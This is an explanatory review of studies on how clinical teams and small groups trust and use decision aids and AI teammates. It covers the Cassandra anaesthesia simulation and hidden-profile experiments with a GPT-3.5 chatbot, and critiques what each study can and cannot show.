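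Someone who notices an error may also lack the authority to act on it. Melissa Beebe, a nurse, needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. A nurse who challenges an alert after a senior colleague has endorsed it is also challenging that colleague.

One member's trust in a decision aid can spread to the rest of the group, which is part of what Cohen and colleagues mean by emergent team trust. Suppose, as an invented example, that three clinicians each have a 50% chance of noticing that an alert is wrong. If they judge it independently and always speak up, the group catches 1 − 0.5³ of the errors, or 87.5%. If those who notice an error speak up only 60% of the time, the group catches 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If two of them adopt the view of whoever speaks first, the group catches 50%, the same as one clinician alone. Distrust can spread too. A consultant who calls the alert useless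 could lead a whole ward to ignore it when it is right.

### Agency in trauma teams

In *Beyond Decision Making*, Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues (2025) studied how trauma teams work together by reviewing videos of 12 paediatric resuscitations and reanalysing 27 interviews with team members.

The researchers used actor-network theory, which examines how people and objects together produce a result. In this theory, an "actant" is anything that affects what happens, so a monitor can be an actant without having intentions. They found that agency, roughly the capacity to affect what happens next, can shift within a team during an emergency. For example, a team leader may order a blood transfusion, but the next step may depend on the nurse who is trying to find a vein. An aid designed only for the leader would be of little use to that nurse. The researchers therefore want designers to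 support agency and collaboration as well as decisions.

They also compare AI aids to clinical practice guidelines and suggest that aids may influence clinicians' training and their "clinical gaze", meaning how they look at a patient. A doctor who trains with a display of ten warning signs might become very good at spotting those ten and worse at noticing anything else. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, because the people interviewed were imagining future systems. The study is therefore better evidence about existing teams than about how an aid would change them.

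### Cassandra in the operating theatre

Wolf and colleagues gave some teams an aid and compared them with teams that had none. They observed 14 pairs at a German university hospital, each with an anaesthesiologist and an anaesthetic nurse. In a full-scale simulation, the pairs looked after a manikin during an appendix operation. Two minutes in, the manikin began to show signs of malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetics. The team has to stop the anaesthetic gas that triggered the reaction and give the drug dantrolene, but the early signs could also fit many other conditions.

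Seven pairs had an aid called Cassandra on a touchscreen that both members could see and reach. The team first enters the diagnosis it suspects, and the screen then shows it with six alternatives in order of probability. Boxes under each diagnosis show its symptoms in green if present, grey if absent and blue if the team must check them. A hidden researcher updated the boxes as the patient's condition changed.

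The researchers filmed the pairs and analysed their conversations and gestures. Cassandra changed most steps of the diagnosis.

| Step | Without Cassandra | With Cassandra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering evidence | Some pairs did not order an arterial blood test | All seven pairs ordered one |
| Consulting | The anaesthesiologist usually telephoned a senior doctor, and the nurse heard one side of the call | Most pairs consulted Cassandra first and called the senior doctor later, to report the diagnosis and ask for staff |
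| Weighing alternatives | Pairs said little about other diagnoses | Pairs discussed other diagnoses aloud and usually checked symptoms in the order shown |
| Taking precautions | Pairs often stopped the gas early, on a tentative diagnosis | Pairs stopped the gas later |

In five of six teams without Cassandra, the telephone consultation did not influence the decision because the anaesthesiologist had already made it.

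Nurses took a much more active part when the pair had Cassandra. In one pair, the nurse entered the suspected diagnosis and read out the symptoms while the anaesthesiologist prepared an infusion. In another, the nurse counted the green boxes aloud until the anaesthesiologist, who was still wondering about sepsis, agreed to start treatment. The anaesthesiologists remained in charge, but the nurses had evidence to point to when they disagreed. Counting boxes is a crude argument, though, because some symptoms matter more than others, and it could be just as persuasive for a wrong diagnosis.

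Nurses with Cassandra also reported a significantly lower workload (7.7 against 10.7 on a standard questionnaire). Wolf and colleagues think that nurses without Cassandra found it tiring and frustrating to follow the anaesthesiologist's thinking when they could hear only one side of a telephone call. The anaesthesiologists' scores differed less (9.9 against 11.5), and that difference could be due to chance.

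Cassandra did not make diagnosis detectably faster. Pairs averaged 545 seconds with it and 519 without it, but each group had only seven pairs, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Times varied less among the pairs with Cassandra. Wolf and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it made teams more alike, although the difference in spread was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

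They also conclude that Cassandra led to sounder diagnoses. The pairs who used it did check more, but the simulation was a poor test of whether checking helped. It ended only when the team ordered dantrolene, so all 14 pairs reached the right diagnosis, and those with Cassandra had suspected it for some time. Careful checking matters most when the first idea is wrong, and here it was right. Checking also made the pairs with Cassandra slower to stop the gas. Switching to a different anaesthetic does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so Wolf and colleagues suggest displaying precautions like this beside the symptoms.

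### The hidden-profile task

Both members of an anaesthetic pair can look at the same monitor, but in many groups each member knows something that the others do not. Psychologists study such groups with the hidden-profile task, in which members can identify the best choice only by pooling what they know.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, used a version in which a three-person committee chooses a pilot for an airline from four candidates. There are ten facts about each candidate. Each member learns four that everyone gets and two that nobody else has.

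| Candidate | What each member knows | What the committee knows together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha, Beta and Delta | 4 good points and 2 bad points each | 4 good points and 6 bad points each |
| Gamma | 3 good points and 3 bad points | 7 good points and 3 bad points |

To any one member, Gamma looks like the worst candidate. Together, the members know enough to see that Gamma is the best.

Groups usually fail this task, and Zercher and colleagues use a theory that explains why. People negotiate over the preferences they arrived with instead of collecting facts. They spend more time discussing what everyone already knows. They also give more weight to a fact when someone else can confirm it, which psychologists call social validation. The same could happen on a ward where a nurse has noticed that a patient is confused and a pharmacist knows the patient has just started a new drug.

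### An AI that knows everything, or only part

Zercher and colleagues ran the task with 215 students in 81 teams. Some teams had only people. The others included "Alex", a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers introduced as part of the team. Alex had all 40 facts in some of these teams, while in the rest it replaced the third member and had only that member's 24. Students knew Alex had relevant information but not how much. They memorised their own facts, then talked face to face for up to 30 minutes. The researchers filmed the discussions and measured each person's trust in Alex afterwards.

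| Measure | People only | Alex with all the facts | Alex with some of the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 25 teams of three people | 28 teams of three people | 28 teams of two people |
| Alex's recommendation | None | Gamma (right) | Alpha, Beta or Delta (wrong) |
| Unshared facts that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed Alex's recommendation | Not applicable | 79% | 41% |
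| Average trust in Alex, from 1 to 5 | Not applicable | 3.47 | 3.21 |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

A team that guessed would choose Gamma 25% of the time, so only the fully informed Alex clearly helped. That result is less impressive because Alex already had everything the three people knew, so the team could succeed by accepting its answer. Few hospital aids have all the information the staff have.

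The partly informed Alex is more like a real aid. The two people could confirm 16 of its 24 facts from memory, but neither could confirm the other eight. Zercher and colleagues think this lack of social validation made people suspicious of Alex in general. In the videos, these teams often seemed more surprised by a new fact from Alex than by one from a person. They questioned its answers more and discussed its unshared facts at length, but 86% of the teams chose a candidate whom at least one member had preferred from the start. All eight teams that chose Gamma had a member who favoured it before the discussion.

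These teams were right to reject Alex's recommendation, which was wrong, but they needed its facts, which were correct, to find the best candidate. It is therefore too simple to say that they trusted Alex too little. They should have trusted the facts but not the recommendation, and a single trust score cannot show whether they did. They also seldom typed their own facts into the chat, although doing so would have given Alex more complete information.

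"Distrust" is also a strong word for an average trust rating of 3.21 out of 5, which is above the midpoint and only a quarter of a point below the rating for the fully informed Alex. Because people rated their trust after the discussion, low trust may have been a result of Alex's unhelpfulness as well as a reason for rejecting its advice.

The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that people trust information from AI only if they can check it against their own knowledge. The experiment does not establish this, because the two versions of Alex differed in how much information they had, whether their recommendation was right and how many people they worked with, as well as whether people could confirm their facts. To isolate social validation, researchers would have to keep Alex's facts and advice the same and vary only what its teammates knew.

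GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and the researchers hid how much information Alex had. People might have treated its advice differently if it had first told them that it had seen only six of the ten facts about each candidate. Participants saw both versions of Alex more as a tool than as a team member, even when it was called part of the team.

### Trust in a new AI member

In an earlier study, *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people to imagine belonging to a five-member team organising an author's book tour. Either an AI or a human then replaced the team's data analyst. People rated the AI as less trustworthy than the human and had less faith in its good intentions, but they were about as confident in its competence and reliability.

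Participants' trust behaviour did not differ either, though it was measured rather indirectly. They chose how the team should handle two situations, for example whether a supervisor should distribute the tasks or the team should decide together. Someone could prefer a collective decision without trusting the new analyst much. Nobody worked with the AI or the rest of the team, so the results reflect first impressions of a written profile.

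*Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes two more experiments by Georganta and Ulfert, in which people did interact. In the first, 494 people worked in pairs, as a designer and a software developer, to persuade a chief executive to fund a fitness app. In some pairs the developer was supposedly an AI but was really a participant trained to communicate like one. People trusted a human teammate more than a supposed AI, and rated the human as more trustworthy and more similar to themselves. Hedrih attributes these ratings to the developers, but they presumably came from the designers, since only they had a supposed AI as a teammate. In the second experiment, 318 people worked in threes, with a marketing expert added, and the gap in trust disappeared. Performance did not differ between human teams and supposed human-AI teams in either experiment.

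A second human may make an AI seem less strange, as Musick and colleagues' island game also suggested, but differences between the two samples could instead explain the results here. The second experiment had only 106 groups of three, compared with about 247 pairs in the first, so it was less likely to detect a small gap. Some of its participants also came from a different university.

These experiments also leave a gap in the evidence, because none of them compared real AI software with a human newcomer. Those that included a human newcomer used an imaginary AI or a person playing the AI, while Zercher and colleagues used real software but no human newcomer.

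### Real work and laboratory pairs

An experiment with one person and one aid usually begins with the information already on the screen and ends with a decision. Observing real work can show that the problem occurs before or after that. Zellner, Sarcevic and colleagues (2025) reviewed videos of 25 resuscitations in *Addressing Teamwork Delays during Life-Saving Interventions through an Activity Theory-Informed Analysis* to find which activities most often delayed the control of bleeding. They also examined what people were trying to achieve when they spoke. If a team has already decided on a treatment and is waiting for someone to carry it out, a more accurate recommendation will not save time.

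Much of the work that makes an aid usable also happens before anyone sees its output. Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) make this point in *Before Deployment* about the early introduction of AI into MRI scanning for acute stroke. Participants in laboratory studies don't see this work, because somebody has done it before they use the system.

Observation can also show whether people use their formal powers, such as the power to override an algorithm. According to *Redefining intelligence*, there has been little research on how hospital staff work with algorithms from day to day. In policing and criminal justice, where there has been more research, the people who supervise algorithms often fail to scrutinise them and rarely use their own judgement.

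Someone observing a hospital ward can seldom tell why staff behaviour changed. If a nurse speaks up more after an aid arrives, the cause may be the aid, a new consultant or a quieter month. The correct answer to a case may never become known, and researchers cannot ethically give staff wrong recommendations about real patients to see who objects. In a laboratory, they can assign the aid at random, plant errors and record what each person thought before the discussion. Such records allowed Zercher and colleagues to tell that teams had fallen back on their initial preferences.

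The Cassandra simulation had some of the advantages of both. Most of the pairs had worked together before, and the researchers could watch how they behaved with colleagues as well as what they decided. The simulation also gave all 14 pairs the same case of malignant hyperthermia, which only three of the participants had ever encountered in real life. But the researchers could not see how the pairs would use Cassandra after a year, because each pair used it for a single emergency.
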